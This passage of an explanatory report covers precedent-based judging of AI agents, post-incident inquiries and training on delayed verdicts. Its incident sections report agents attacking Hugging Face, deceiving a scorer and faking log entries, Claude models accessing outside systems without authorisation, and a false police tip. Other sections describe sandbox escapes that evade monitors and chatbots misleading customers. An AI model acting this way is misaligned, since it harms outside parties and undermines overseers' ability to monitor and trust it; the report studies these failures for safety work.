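Accuracy also depended somewhat on the number of retrieved cases. In most groups it stopped improving somewhere between three and ten, but with only one or three it was unpredictable because a single misleading case could change the result.

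These experiments measured how well precedents reproduce a group's decisions, not whether the decisions were right. The comparison also favoured precedents in one respect, because both toxicity groups received the same guidelines while the precedents contained each group's own ratings. Some samples were also tiny, and the human result for r/Coronavirus rests on a single batch of ten comments.

The method counts precedents without ranking the reasons behind them, which can lead to mistakes. Suppose an agent wants to delete shared files and finds five precedents, in which reviewers approved three deletions of unshared files and condemned two deletions of shared ones. Deletion wins by three to two, even though both cases about shared files went the other way. A careful selector would have marked the three approvals as not applicable, so the result depends heavily on how well the selector judges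 relevance.

### Illustrative cases and clearer principles

Developers can also use cases to explain their written rules to a model. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of prompt on three small or medium-sized open models. One contained a long list of safety rules, and the other a short instruction with illustrative cases. The long list made all three models less helpful with harmless requests. The cases protected better against harmful requests than the list did, but either prompt could make a model more vulnerable. In one test, a program repeatedly reworded harmful requests to get the model to comply. Against Llama 3 8B, it succeeded 44% of the time with neither prompt, 78% with the rules and 72% with the cases.

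Training worked better than prompting. After training on 500 examples of reasoning from the rules, the same model gave in to 38% of the attacks, compared with 30% after training on reasoning from the cases. A version that used reinforcement learning reduced this to 20%. The model also answered 89.1% of harmless requests, up slightly from 88.0% before this training.

Jin and colleagues used cases written to illustrate a known answer, not decisions in real disputes. They also didn't test the short instruction without any cases, so some of the improvement may have come from leaving out the long list.

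Courts also have methods for interpreting written law, and *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* applies some of them to the principles developers write for their models. The study adapted 56 principles from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. Five language models judged whether responses in real conversations complied with each principle. For 20 principles, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations.

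The study measured disagreement by entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of judges who give each verdict. Entropy is 0 when all the judges agree and 1 when they split evenly between two verdicts. On the five principles that caused the most disagreement, entropy was highest or nearly highest when the judges received no guidance on interpretation. Telling all the judges to read a principle narrowly (according to its words) or broadly (according to its purpose) often reduced their disagreement, but no single method worked best for every principle.

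The other remedy was to rewrite the principles. One model judged each conversation using 12 methods of interpretation, while another searched for wording that would make the 12 verdicts agree. For a duty to "minimize overall threats to humanity", the verdicts had an average entropy of 0.41, about the level produced when one verdict out of 12 differs from the rest. The revised version, "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", lowered the average to 0.03.

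Judges can agree on how to apply a revised rule even if it no longer expresses what its writers intended. In another example, a duty to "discourage and oppose" torture became a duty not to "promote or condone" it. A soup recipe clearly doesn't promote or condone torture, but it arguably doesn't discourage and oppose it either, which may be why the judges agreed more under the new wording. However, most of the seven people who checked the selected revisions saw no substantial change in meaning. An operator could also replace "take reasonable care" with "never delete a file that has no backup". Judges would then agree about almost every case, but they would condemn the first agent, whose deletion the reviewer thought reasonable.

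Caputo (2025), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, argues that developers should combine principles with cases. A principle such as fairness is too vague to predict what a model will do in a new situation. Cases are more concrete, but any two are similar and different in endless ways, so cases alone can't determine which similarities matter. In Feng and colleagues' procedure, experts decide this at the start and may leave out what other people consider important.

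Caputo proposes that members of the public choose principles, a language model invents cases that test them, and people then decide the cases and explain their decisions. People who chose different principles may still agree about a case. Someone who cares about property and someone who cares about efficiency might both condemn the deletion of another team's files. Their shared verdict can guide an agent even though their reasons differ. Nobody has yet shown that this method works better than principles or cases alone, and Caputo calls for experiments.

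### Disputed cases are unusual

Even a large collection of rulings can mislead an agent about how people judge ordinary conduct. Caputo cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's observation that most applications of a rule are clear, while the cases that reach court are often borderline. Suppose agents make 1,000 deletions. Nine hundred are plainly reasonable, and nobody complains. Eighty are plainly careless, and the provider compensates the users immediately. Reviewers decide the other 20 and condemn 10. An agent that looked only at the rulings would think half of all deletions are careless, when the true figure is 9%. It might then refuse tasks or ask for permission far too often.

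This matters less if the agent uses the rulings to find the limit rather than to estimate how often agents exceed it. On Horty's account, a reviewer's approval of a borderline deletion is especially useful because it also covers every stronger case for deletion. Methods that count precedents are more vulnerable. Chen and Zhang chose Reddit communities whose moderators didn't lean strongly towards keeping or removing comments, so it is unclear how well their method would work with a more one-sided collection.

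Developers can add clear cases that nobody would bother to dispute. Feng and colleagues prefer cases on which people have firm views, because ambiguous ones make weak precedents. But a collection of only clear cases would offer little help near the limit of what a norm allows, where an agent most needs guidance.

Some old rulings may be too harsh because the reviewers knew that things had gone badly. Precedent spreads this error, since one harsh ruling binds judges in every case that is at least as bad. A developer can have new reviewers judge the old records with the outcomes removed, then discard the rulings they don't confirm. Good precedents may also protect against hindsight bias, as they seem to when American judges rule on police searches.

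### Arguing about similarity

A judge who dislikes a precedent can usually find a way to distinguish the new case from it. One reviewer might say it doesn't matter whether other teams use the files, because a program can regenerate them for everyone. Another might say it matters a great deal, because the other teams never agreed to a cleanup.

The reason model doesn't settle this dispute, but it limits what counts as a valid distinction. The reviewer must identify a fact that weighs against the agent and was absent from the earlier case, so a different folder name isn't enough. A list of factors agreed in advance narrows the choice further, although it may omit something important that nobody foresaw. Chen and Zhang point out that recording which precedents each decision-maker accepted also helps others see exactly where they disagreed.

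An agent that selects its own precedents may accept every case that favours deletion and dismiss the rest if training has rewarded it for finishing tasks. A developer could have a separate model look for the strongest precedent against deletion, much as HYPO constructed arguments for both sides.

Simple factors also ignore differences of degree. A file that one other team opened last year counts as shared, and so does a file that ten teams use every day. Later versions of Horty's account allow for facts that come in degrees, though they make ranking reasons more complicated.

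### When standards change

Old rulings can become outdated. If new software can back up a folder in a second, a ruling that excused an agent for having no backup is no longer a good guide. The agent could have made an instant backup, and this new fact counts against it, so a judge can distinguish the old case without overruling it. Later agents will learn from the new ruling that they should use the software.

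Sometimes a new case has the same relevant facts as an old one, but people's values have changed. Chen and Zhang note that the norms of online communities shift as new members join. A collection of cases can then contain contradictory rulings, whereas Horty's basic model assumes that earlier rulings are consistent. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* proposes resolving such conflicts by considering when each case was decided and how senior the court was. An operator could similarly let a recent ruling prevail over an older one, and a senior reviewer's ruling over a junior's.

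An operator who changes the standard should also announce the change, since an agent can't follow a ruling that nobody has made yet. Reviewers should judge earlier deletions by the rulings available at the time, because the agents' decision records contained nothing newer.

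## What can an inquiry after an incident establish?

Before a reviewer can apply a precedent to an agent's conduct, someone has to establish what the agent did, what it knew and why it acted. After a serious incident, this can require a separate inquiry. Armies, airlines and hospitals have held such inquiries for decades, and in 2026 AI developers and outside researchers published several about AI agents.

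### Four kinds of inquiry

The US Army developed the after-action review in the 1970s for training exercises. Soon after an exercise, the soldiers who took part discuss what they meant to do, what happened, why the two differed and what to do next time. A facilitator asks questions instead of grading the unit, and junior soldiers may contradict their officers. The review is for the participants, so outsiders usually learn little from it.

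Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, the sole purpose of an air accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame or liability. Specialists study flight recorders and wreckage and interview the crew, looking for every factor that contributed, including training, design and working hours. They then publish recommendations.

In January 2009, a US Airways jet lost thrust in both engines after hitting geese over New York, and the captain landed it on the Hudson River. Investigators used simulators to test whether he could have reached an airport. Pilots who turned around immediately got back to LaGuardia in 7 of 13 attempts, but they already knew what had gone wrong. When the investigators added a 35-second delay for recognising the problem and choosing a response, the simulated flight crashed.

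In a hospital's morbidity and mortality conference, doctors meet privately to discuss deaths and complications and learn from them. Most American states keep these discussions out of malpractice suits, but doctors still may not speak frankly. In 2003, Pierluissi and colleagues reported that conference leaders at four American teaching hospitals seldom said explicitly that somebody had made an error.

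A court-like inquiry is useful when the public needs an account and witnesses may be unwilling to give one. Under Britain's Inquiries Act 2005, the chair can compel people to testify and hand over documents. The chair can't rule on civil or criminal liability, but may state facts from which others will infer it. Such inquiries can be slow. The final report on the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people in London in June 2017, came out in September 2024.

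### Keeping learning apart from blame

People who expect punishment have a reason to hide their mistakes. In 2001, Denmark changed its law so that air traffic controllers could report their own mistakes confidentially and without penalty. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The increase doesn't prove that flying became safer, but investigators can't study a near miss that nobody reports. Blaming one person can also end an inquiry too early, leaving a faulty procedure in place for the next person.

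Few safety specialists want to abolish blame. The psychologist James Reason and the engineer David Marx popularised the idea of a just culture, which distinguishes error, risk-taking and recklessness. An agent that tries to make a backup but saves it to the wrong disk has made an error, and the remedy may be a better tool. If the agent skips the backup because it has stopped noticing the danger after many safe migrations, it is taking a risk, and someone should correct the habit and whatever encouraged it. If it recognises a serious danger to the only copy of the customers' data and skips the backup anyway to finish sooner, it is reckless. Employers discipline people for recklessness, and an operator might withdraw a reckless agent. The distinction doesn't depend on whether the data survived, although an investigator who knows the outcome may be quicker to see recklessness.

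Reason also recommended a substitution test, in which investigators consider whether other people with similar training would have done the same thing in that situation. If so, punishing one person will probably change little.

Critics object that a just culture can shield careless people. The physicians Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost argued in 2009 that hospitals had taken "no blame" too far. They proposed temporarily suspending doctors who had the training and means to clean their hands but repeatedly failed to do so. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker raised the separate problem of who decides where error ends and recklessness begins. An employer may prefer finding one worker reckless to admitting that a procedure is dangerous. A common compromise is to let a safety inquiry promise confidentiality while a separate body decides on punishment, but that body may then lack some of the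 most candid evidence.

### Do debriefs improve performance?

In 2013, Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli pooled 46 samples with 2,136 participants and found that debriefs improved performance by d = 0.67 on average. The average person or team with a debrief did better than about 75% of those without one. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe the gain as about 25%, which seems to refer to the move from the 50th percentile to the 75th, not to 25% more output. In 2021, Nathanael Keiser and Winfred Arthur pooled 61 studies covering 915 teams and 3,499 individuals and found a somewhat larger average effect, d = 0.79.

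These are large effects for so little effort, but most of the evidence comes from training, where people soon repeat a similar task. It is weaker evidence on whether a long inquiry prevents rare disasters. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli also included only debriefs meant for development rather than punishment, so their result can't show that debriefs work because they leave out blame.

Debriefs can be useful after successes as well as failures. In a 2005 study of Israeli soldiers on navigation exercises, Shmuel Ellis and Inbar Davidi found that those who reviewed both improved more than those who reviewed only their failures. An operator who studies only the migrations that lost data may miss what careful agents do differently.

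### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI investigated why its safeguards had failed and, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, had outside advisers such as the security firm CrowdStrike check the main findings. It also invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to study the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

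The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an unsanctioned message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. At first OpenAI gave them only about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, it provided a much broader set. To test the new set, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

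About 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks they could not complete by the permitted method. They could produce the right answers by other means, but believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them, so they looked for ways to deceive it. OpenAI had set up no such check. An inquiry into the agents' actions alone would have struggled to explain why agents that already had the answers kept going.

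METR had a language model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, based on their written reasoning. An agent could have several motives. The model classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts. It classified 25 as having been assigned the work by another agent, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. METR had no time to check these classifications closely.

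The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. At least one refused to take part, but a search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human and none that did so. These findings make it hard to call the attack an innocent error.

METR acknowledges that much remains uncertain. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. About 5% of the agents in the attack had been running on the same model. Sol made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change as harmless. METR couldn't rule out that Sol was being deliberately misleading.

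The logs weren't fully reliable either. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had faked while testing ways to deceive the scorer. All the fakes METR found were small and obvious, but better ones would have been harder to find, so a complete log is good evidence only if the agent can't alter it.

OpenAI and METR had also agreed in advance that the inquiry wouldn't cover the company's safeguards, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether there was a wider pattern of similar incidents. OpenAI could remove confidential information, though METR says it disclosed any other important omissions. METR acknowledges that its concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. An air accident investigator, by contrast, can demand records and doesn't need an airline's invitation.

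### Anthropic changes its explanation

Anthropic investigated its own models after four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but they had it because of a configuration mistake.

In July 2026, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had repeatedly written that the internet they could see was a simulation. In its September assessment, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. It now attributed the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing, and to recklessness, meaning a willingness to cause harm in order to complete a task.

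The company's first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed a set that contained the fourth incident. The company then searched 481 million transcripts, found no other incidents of similar or worse severity, and arranged for METR to investigate independently.

In one test of the models' explanations, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Claude Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from that model's incident separately. The copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly said so about only 1%. The model could therefore recognise that the evidence came from real systems, but mostly didn't while pursuing its task.

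Anthropic also stopped the transcript at many points and questioned the model. Around the time Mythos 5 committed to its plan, up to about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. Later, almost none did. This suggests that it knew of the risk when it chose the plan, although it may not have considered the risk until it was asked. The answers also depended on how Anthropic asked. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time under ordinary questioning and 27% when told that the operators wouldn't read its answer.

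### Running the agent again

An accident investigator can put other pilots in a simulator, but can't return the original pilot to the same moment with no memory of what followed. An investigator can come close to this with an AI agent by restoring the transcript up to a chosen point and letting the model continue from there many times.

An internal research model at Anthropic stopped its attack after recognising the name of a real company. When Anthropic re-ran it from that point for up to ten actions at a time, it backed off in only 5.5% of runs, so the original log alone could give a reader too favourable a view of the model's judgment. Over a longer period, the chance of stopping depends on whether its decisions are independent. It would be more likely than not to stop within 130 actions if it had a fresh 5.5% chance in every ten (1 − 0.945¹³ ≈ 0.52), but it might never stop if whatever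 made it continue once would make it continue every time. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

Investigators can also change one fact before a re-run to see whether it affects the agent's choice. The table shows how often the models continued to act against outside systems. The measures differ between models, so only results for the same model are comparable.

| Model | What Anthropic changed | Share of re-runs in which it continued |
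|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Nothing | About 45% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Added stronger signs that the systems were real | About 45% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Added a plain statement that they were real | 0% by the original route |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company was real | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
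| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added an operator's note forbidding access | 0% |
| Internal research model | Nothing | 94.5% |
| Internal research model | Made the company look fictional | 100% |
| Internal research model | Began its reasoning with a statement that the systems were real | 0% |

Opus 4.7 had written that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission. The re-runs support this account, since its behaviour changed with evidence about permission but not with evidence that the company was real. Its fault was closer to failing to check, because it questioned its authority in only 1.5% of re-runs. Mythos 5 is more worrying, because stronger signs that the systems were real made it much more likely to say that they might be, yet it continued just as often.

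Anthropic also ran a version of Reason's substitution test by giving other models the same transcripts. Mythos 5 itself held back in about 23% of re-runs at the point where it had originally committed to its plan. Most of the other models held back more than half the time, and Claude Opus 5 always did. But Opus 5 almost never held back in the research model's transcript, so a model that does well in one situation may do badly in another.

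These substitutes inherited another model's earlier actions, which may have influenced them. Anthropic found that a model can tend to continue a course of action already under way in a transcript. A reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of re-runs when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Re-running an agent from halfway through an incident may therefore show how it continues misconduct, not how likely it is to begin. Another model also often had to invent the responses of outside systems, and language models graded most of the results.

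Detecting rare behaviour takes many re-runs. If an agent does something in 1% of runs, there is a 37% chance that the behaviour won't appear in any of 100 re-runs (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Re-runs also require the model to still be available. METR couldn't query the main model in the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. Restricting a dangerous model is sensible, but investigators may need secure access to a preserved copy.

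Suppose an agent skipped a backup and lost a database. An operator could re-run the agent 100 times from just before that decision. If it skips the backup in only 4 runs, the original omission was probably a rare lapse, but 96 would indicate a habit that other copies of the model probably share. The operator could then repeat the test after telling the agent that no other copy of the data exists. If the agent now makes the backup, it had probably underestimated the risk. If it still doesn't, it may be reckless. None of these results establishes how much care was reasonable.

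### A false tip to the police

In October 2026, Anthropic reported further unintended actions by its models during evaluations and internal use. In one case, which Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) dates to July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and submitted a tip to the police.

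Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes from the company's report. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description", but the page contained no description. The model's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

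The message and instructions show what the model did and which precaution was missing, but not whether it treated the form as practice material or understood that detectives might read its answer. Re-running the model with an added sentence explaining who reads the tips could help distinguish the two.

Developers can make some improvements without settling such questions, because some precautions work whatever the agents believed. Anthropic suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. After the earlier incidents, it had built a system that detects and blocks attempts to escape a test environment, which its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest evaluations, tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring after agents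 acted against real people during one of its evaluations, as its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes.

### What agents don't write down

An agent's written reasoning is the most direct evidence of its motives, but it may be incomplete. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

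*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese technology news report from 凤凰网科技, gives some of the institute's figures. Without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Previously tested models could only solve problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes. An agent might therefore be able to work out a fairly complicated plan without leaving any of it in the log, though these results don't show that agents do so.

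Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. They still had difficulty when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words, which offers some reassurance about agents that work for days and write at great length. The institute has no figures on how often models leave content out in ordinary use. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents planned openly in their reasoning to deceive the scorer, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read it.

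Records of actions can be misleading too. The institute told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which restrict what an agent can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. Investigators have an advantage over this monitor because they already know that something went wrong and can spend weeks on the record.

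Written reasoning can also be persuasive when it is wrong. Anthropic tested new monitors on its earlier incidents and found that the monitors that read the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case. The model's reasoning described everything as simulated, which led these monitors to conclude that no real harm was occurring. An investigator can reduce this risk by having one reviewer judge the agent's actions and the evidence it had before another reads the agent's explanation.

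## How can an agent be trained on verdicts that come late?

An inquiry can spend weeks on one incident, but reinforcement learning needs a score for each of thousands of attempts. A developer who wants an agent to take reasonable care when it runs a migration could score it on the raw outcome, such as the hours the company loses. Alternatively, a judge could give a verdict on the decision record, with or without knowing how the migration turned out.

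### How many runs each signal needs

Suppose the developer runs the migration n times with a backup and n times without one, then compares the average costs. Skipping the backup costs 3 hours on average and making it costs 2, so the true difference is 1 hour. But most runs cost 0 hours or 1, and a few cost 100 or more. The variance of a single run's cost is 100² × 0.03 × 0.97 = 291 without a backup and 100² × 0.01 × 0.99 = 99 with one. The standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of its random error, is therefore √(390/n). The true difference equals two standard errors when

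1 = 2 × √(390/n), so n = 1,560.

Even after 1,560 runs of each option, the comparison would still favour skipping the backup about 2% of the time.

Now suppose a judge who sees only the decision record is right 80% of the time, and that the errors are independent. The judge condemns 80% of the runs without a backup and 20% of the runs with one. The difference is 0.6, and each verdict has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so

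0.6 = 2 × √(0.32/n), which gives n ≈ 3.6.

About four runs of each option are enough. Verdicts are much more informative than whether the data survives, because they concern the choice itself, whereas the data usually survives whatever the agent chooses.

This advantage disappears if the errors aren't independent. A judge who thinks backups are unnecessary will make the same mistake on every run. If the judge has a 20% chance of being wrong about the question and always answers it the same way, a thousand verdicts are as likely to be wrong as one. Losses don't have this problem, as long as the developer counts every kind of harm. A provider with many thousands of finished migrations could therefore train on verdicts and check them against its overall loss rates.

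A judge who sees the outcome may also blame the agent for bad luck. Suppose that learning of a loss raises the chance of condemnation from 20% to 55% for an agent that made a backup, and from 80% to 100% for one that didn't. If judges review every run, this hardly changes the average condemnation rates, which become 20.4% and 80.6%, because losses are rare. But if they review only losses, they condemn more than half of the agents they review that had made a backup. With a heavy enough penalty, the agent will learn to make a needless second copy.

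| Signal | Runs of each option needed | Errors that more runs won't remove |
|---|---|---|
| Raw outcome | About 1,560 | Harm that the measure leaves out |
| Verdict on the record alone | About 4 | Mistakes that the judge repeats |
| Verdict after the outcome | About 4, if judges review every run | Repeated mistakes and the effects of hindsight |

### Learning from chance outcomes

In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) tested how much chance interferes with training. Levy trained a small language model in three ways on school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. In the first, the reward depended on how close the model came to the right answer. In the second, Levy treated the answer as a probability and scored the model against a single random draw. If the answer was 30, the target was 100 with a probability of 30% and 0 otherwise. In the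 third, the model earned a reward only for using the correct format.

The model got about 75% of the problems right after training on the true answers, 65% after training on the random draws and 67.5% after training on format alone. Training on the draws was thus no more useful than training without any information about the answers. The draws would reward the right probability in the long run, but Levy estimates that learning from them takes orders of magnitude longer.

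In a note added in October 2026, Levy says the results for chance outcomes are weaker than they first appeared. The training used GRPO, which rescales scores, and later research found that forecasts are better calibrated without this rescaling. The same step led the migrating agent in the earlier example to learn to skip its backup.

Training on real outcomes can work with enough data. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports forecasts that were more accurate and better calibrated than those of the leading reasoning models of the time. According to *FutureWorld* (2026), that training used more than 110,000 events whose results were already known, and few operators have that many comparable migrations to learn from. In *FutureWorld*, agents research questions that are still open and are rewarded once the answers are known. Delay therefore doesn't rule out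 training, though the model may have changed by the time the reward arrives.

Levy also tried replacing the outcomes with prices from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. A price of 30 cents for a contract that pays a dollar implies a probability of about 30%. After training on 512 markets, a small model that had only a short news summary came closer to the market's probabilities than the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. When Levy trained models on the final results of real events instead, they learned to answer 50% to every question.

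A market price resembles a verdict on the decision record, because people set it before they know the outcome. In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu et al. (2026) describe the choice between prices and outcomes as a trade-off between bias and variance. An outcome is authoritative but reveals little about which step helped, while prices provide many intermediate targets but include the traders' mistakes. They also warn that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to produce reasoning that merely rationalises that outcome.

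*Trade-R1* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a model trained to choose Chinese stocks from daily news. When investment returns were the only reward, training raised the portfolio's gain in a four-month test from 32.6% to 37.6%, but it also raised the model's hallucination rate from 2% to 23%. On American stocks, which weren't part of the training, the gain fell from 16.9% to 12.6%.

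Sun and colleagues then added a language-model judge. It checked whether the news supported the model's reasoning, whether the choice followed from the reasoning, and whether the choice fitted the news. The average of these checks gave a score s from 0 to 1. For a return r, measured against the market index, the reward was

r × (0.5 + s) if r was positive, and r × (2 − s) otherwise.

A gain of 10 points counted as 15 with fully supported reasoning and 5 with unsupported reasoning. A loss of 10 points counted as a loss of 10 with fully supported reasoning and 20 with unsupported reasoning. The hallucination rate fell to 0.1%, and the return on Chinese stocks stayed almost the same. On American stocks the model gained 15.3%, which was more than when it was trained on returns alone but less than the untrained model gained.

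Simply multiplying r by s created a loophole, because bad reasoning reduced the penalty for a loss. The reasoning of a model trained this way scored an average of 0.71 on profitable choices and 0.58 on losing ones.

The improvement in reasoning is less impressive than it looks, because Sun and colleagues measured it with the same score they rewarded. Their formula also penalises bad luck. It would reduce the reward for an agent that skipped a backup for no good reason and happened to lose no data, but an agent that made a backup for excellent reasons and lost the data anyway would still receive the full penalty. If the verdict were based on the decision record instead, the second agent would not be penalised.

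### Showing evaluators what happens next

Sometimes a judge needs to predict the consequences of what an agent did, and the agent can influence the prediction. Developers often train chatbots on ratings that people give at the end of a conversation, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A customer who hears from a chatbot that a television has 8K resolution may give a high rating and only later discover that it doesn't.

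Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose showing evaluators a simulated outcome before they give their rating. The name stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. Let U be the benefit the customer eventually gets, s the true state of the world and z the customer's state of mind after the conversation. An immediate rating reflects

foresight value = the average of U over the states s that the customer, given z, believes likely.

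The chatbot's words affect z, so it can raise this value by making the customer too optimistic. Liang and colleagues replace the customer's beliefs with those of a world model, a language model that simulates what happens next:

hindsight value = the average of U over the states s that the world model considers likely.

The world model predicts the state of the world without taking the conversation as input, so the chatbot can't bias the predictions in its own favour. They may still be wrong for other reasons.

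Liang and colleagues also prove a result about how far ahead an evaluator needs to look. Suppose benefits count for less by a factor γ with each step into the future, and the best and worst possible benefits in a step differ by R. If the evaluator sees N steps, the comparison between two chatbots is off by at most

γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the limit is about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. The proof covers only consequences after the last step, so it doesn't guarantee that the simulation is accurate.

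They tested the method on chatbots that recommended products, restaurants and online courses. The customer could choose one of three options, each with a price and eight features, or choose nothing. The chatbot could see the details of every option, but the customer had to ask for them. Choosing nothing scored 0, and choosing an option that failed the customer's requirement scored −1. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price of the one chosen, so paying $1,500 when the cheapest suitable television cost $1,000 scored 0.67.

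A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and evaluators and simulated the outcomes. The table gives results for a Llama-2-7B chatbot in the shopping task, with ratings on a scale from −1 to 1.

| When evaluators gave feedback in training | Satisfaction rating | Actual benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
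| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Customers of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback were very satisfied, but they would have been better off buying nothing. In one example, it claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that none of the televisions did. For restaurants and courses, immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered the actual benefit.

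Liang and colleagues then asked 200 people to shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate feedback and the other trained with hindsight. Right after the conversation, people rated the two almost equally, at 3.74 out of 5 for the immediate-feedback version and 3.69 for the hindsight version. Once buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the item, was 64% for the immediate-feedback version and 23% for the hindsight version. The effects also extended beyond shopping. On a set of hallucination tests, the original model averaged 0.44, compared with 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

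Hindsight works well here because luck has almost no effect on the outcome. The chatbot could see whether a television had 8K resolution, so a disappointed customer is strong evidence of bad advice.

A lost database is much weaker evidence. If evaluators saw one simulated outcome for each migration, they would see a loss in about one in 100 migrations with a backup and might well blame the agent for it. A developer could avoid this by simulating each option many times and showing evaluators only the totals, such as three losses in 100 without a backup and one in 100 with one, so that they knew the risk but not the outcome of any particular run. The simulation would also have to exclude the agent's own account, because an agent could otherwise influence the prediction again by writing that the data was easy to rebuild.

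### Lessons that agents write for themselves

An agent can learn from outcomes without further training. Some systems have an agent write a lesson after each task and read it before the next one. In *Lessons from Luck*, Kazuki Nakayashiki tested whether such lessons make an agent respond to chance.

The experiment used 256 invented tasks, such as exporting sales records every night. Each task had two tools that cost the same. In a log of each tool's last 180 to 365 runs, the better tool succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%. Nakayashiki scripted previous runs in which an agent had chosen the better or the worse tool, and assigned each run a success or a temporary failure. A model wrote a lesson from one of these runs. In a fresh session, the same model saw the log, the previous result and one saved note, and named the tool it would call first.

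Nakayashiki published the protocol and analysis code before collecting about 90,000 answers from eleven models. When the better tool had failed by chance and the models read a lesson drawn from that failure, they chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time. The rate was 0.4% when they read an irrelevant note instead, and also 0.4% when the lesson came from a run in which the better tool had succeeded. Every model could see the full log, so keeping better statistics wouldn't have prevented the effect.

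Results varied widely by model. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool in 39.1% of cases after reading such a lesson, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 27.7%. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Opus wrote in one of its lessons that "one failure is expected variance" and advised keeping the more reliable tool.

Not all of these choices were clear mistakes. In half of the tasks, the model could read in the log that failures were independent, and the lesson's effect was only about 4 percentage points. In the other half, the effect was 18 points, but a model could reasonably have suspected that the better tool still had a fault. Even so, the lesson contained no evidence about the tools that the model didn't already have.

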